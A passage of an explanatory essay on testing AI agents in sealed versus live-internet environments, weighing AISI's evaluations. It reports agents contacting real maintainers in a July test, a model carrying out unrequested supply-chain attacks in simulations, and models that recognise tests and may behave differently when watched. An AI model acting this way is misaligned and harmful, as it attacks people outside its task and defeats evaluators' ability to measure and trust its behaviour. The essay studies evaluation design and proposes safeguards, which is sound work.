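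Running a sealed test many times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent fails all of 43 attempts, the number of runs that AISI gave Mythos 5. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of 43 failures in a row is (1 − p)^43. This is below 5% when p is above about 7%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the agent would succeed less than about 7% of the time in the sealed environment. But with a search engine, the agent might succeed in 40% of its attempts, and the tester couldn't tell this from the sealed runs.

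Underestimating a model can hurt strangers too. If a developer releases a model because it looked weak in a sealed test, criminals can use it against anybody. Supporters of realistic tests could say that avoiding this justifies bothering a few maintainers, which would be a fair argument if the maintainers had agreed to it. AISI also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being careful, so the tests could have done much more harm.

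Testers can get some of this realism without connecting a model to the internet. AISI reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations. It did so in 29.2% of runs with its hacking filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Because the attacks were simulated, no real maintainer had to catch the code. This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal the behavior that caused the trouble in July, though perhaps not how often it would happen outside one.

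Models can often recognize a test, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid with real people, or behave unusually well. Giving an agent internet access doesn't settle whether it believes its situation is real. The agents in AISI's July test contacted real people, but in August AISI still couldn't say to what extent the agents had thought they were in a fictional exercise.

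Testers can also restore much of what an agent loses in a sealed test. They can copy the software it is likely to need, and a stored portion of the web, into the test environment. They can build a private imitation of GitHub and pay people to act as maintainers, who would know about the experiment but not which messages came from the agent. This costs more than giving the agent open internet access, and the imitation will always lack something. But AISI says it already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and was too slow to reconsider open access as models improved, so it seems to have kept the connection open partly out of habit.

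A few tests may still need the live internet, such as those of whether an agent can cope with websites that change every day. For these, a tester could allow only the sites the test requires, have someone outside the team approve the plan, and keep a person on duty who can cut the connection. The agent shouldn't be able to write to strangers. To test whether the agent can deceive people, the tester should recruit volunteers, as a university laboratory would normally have to unless an ethics board agreed otherwise.
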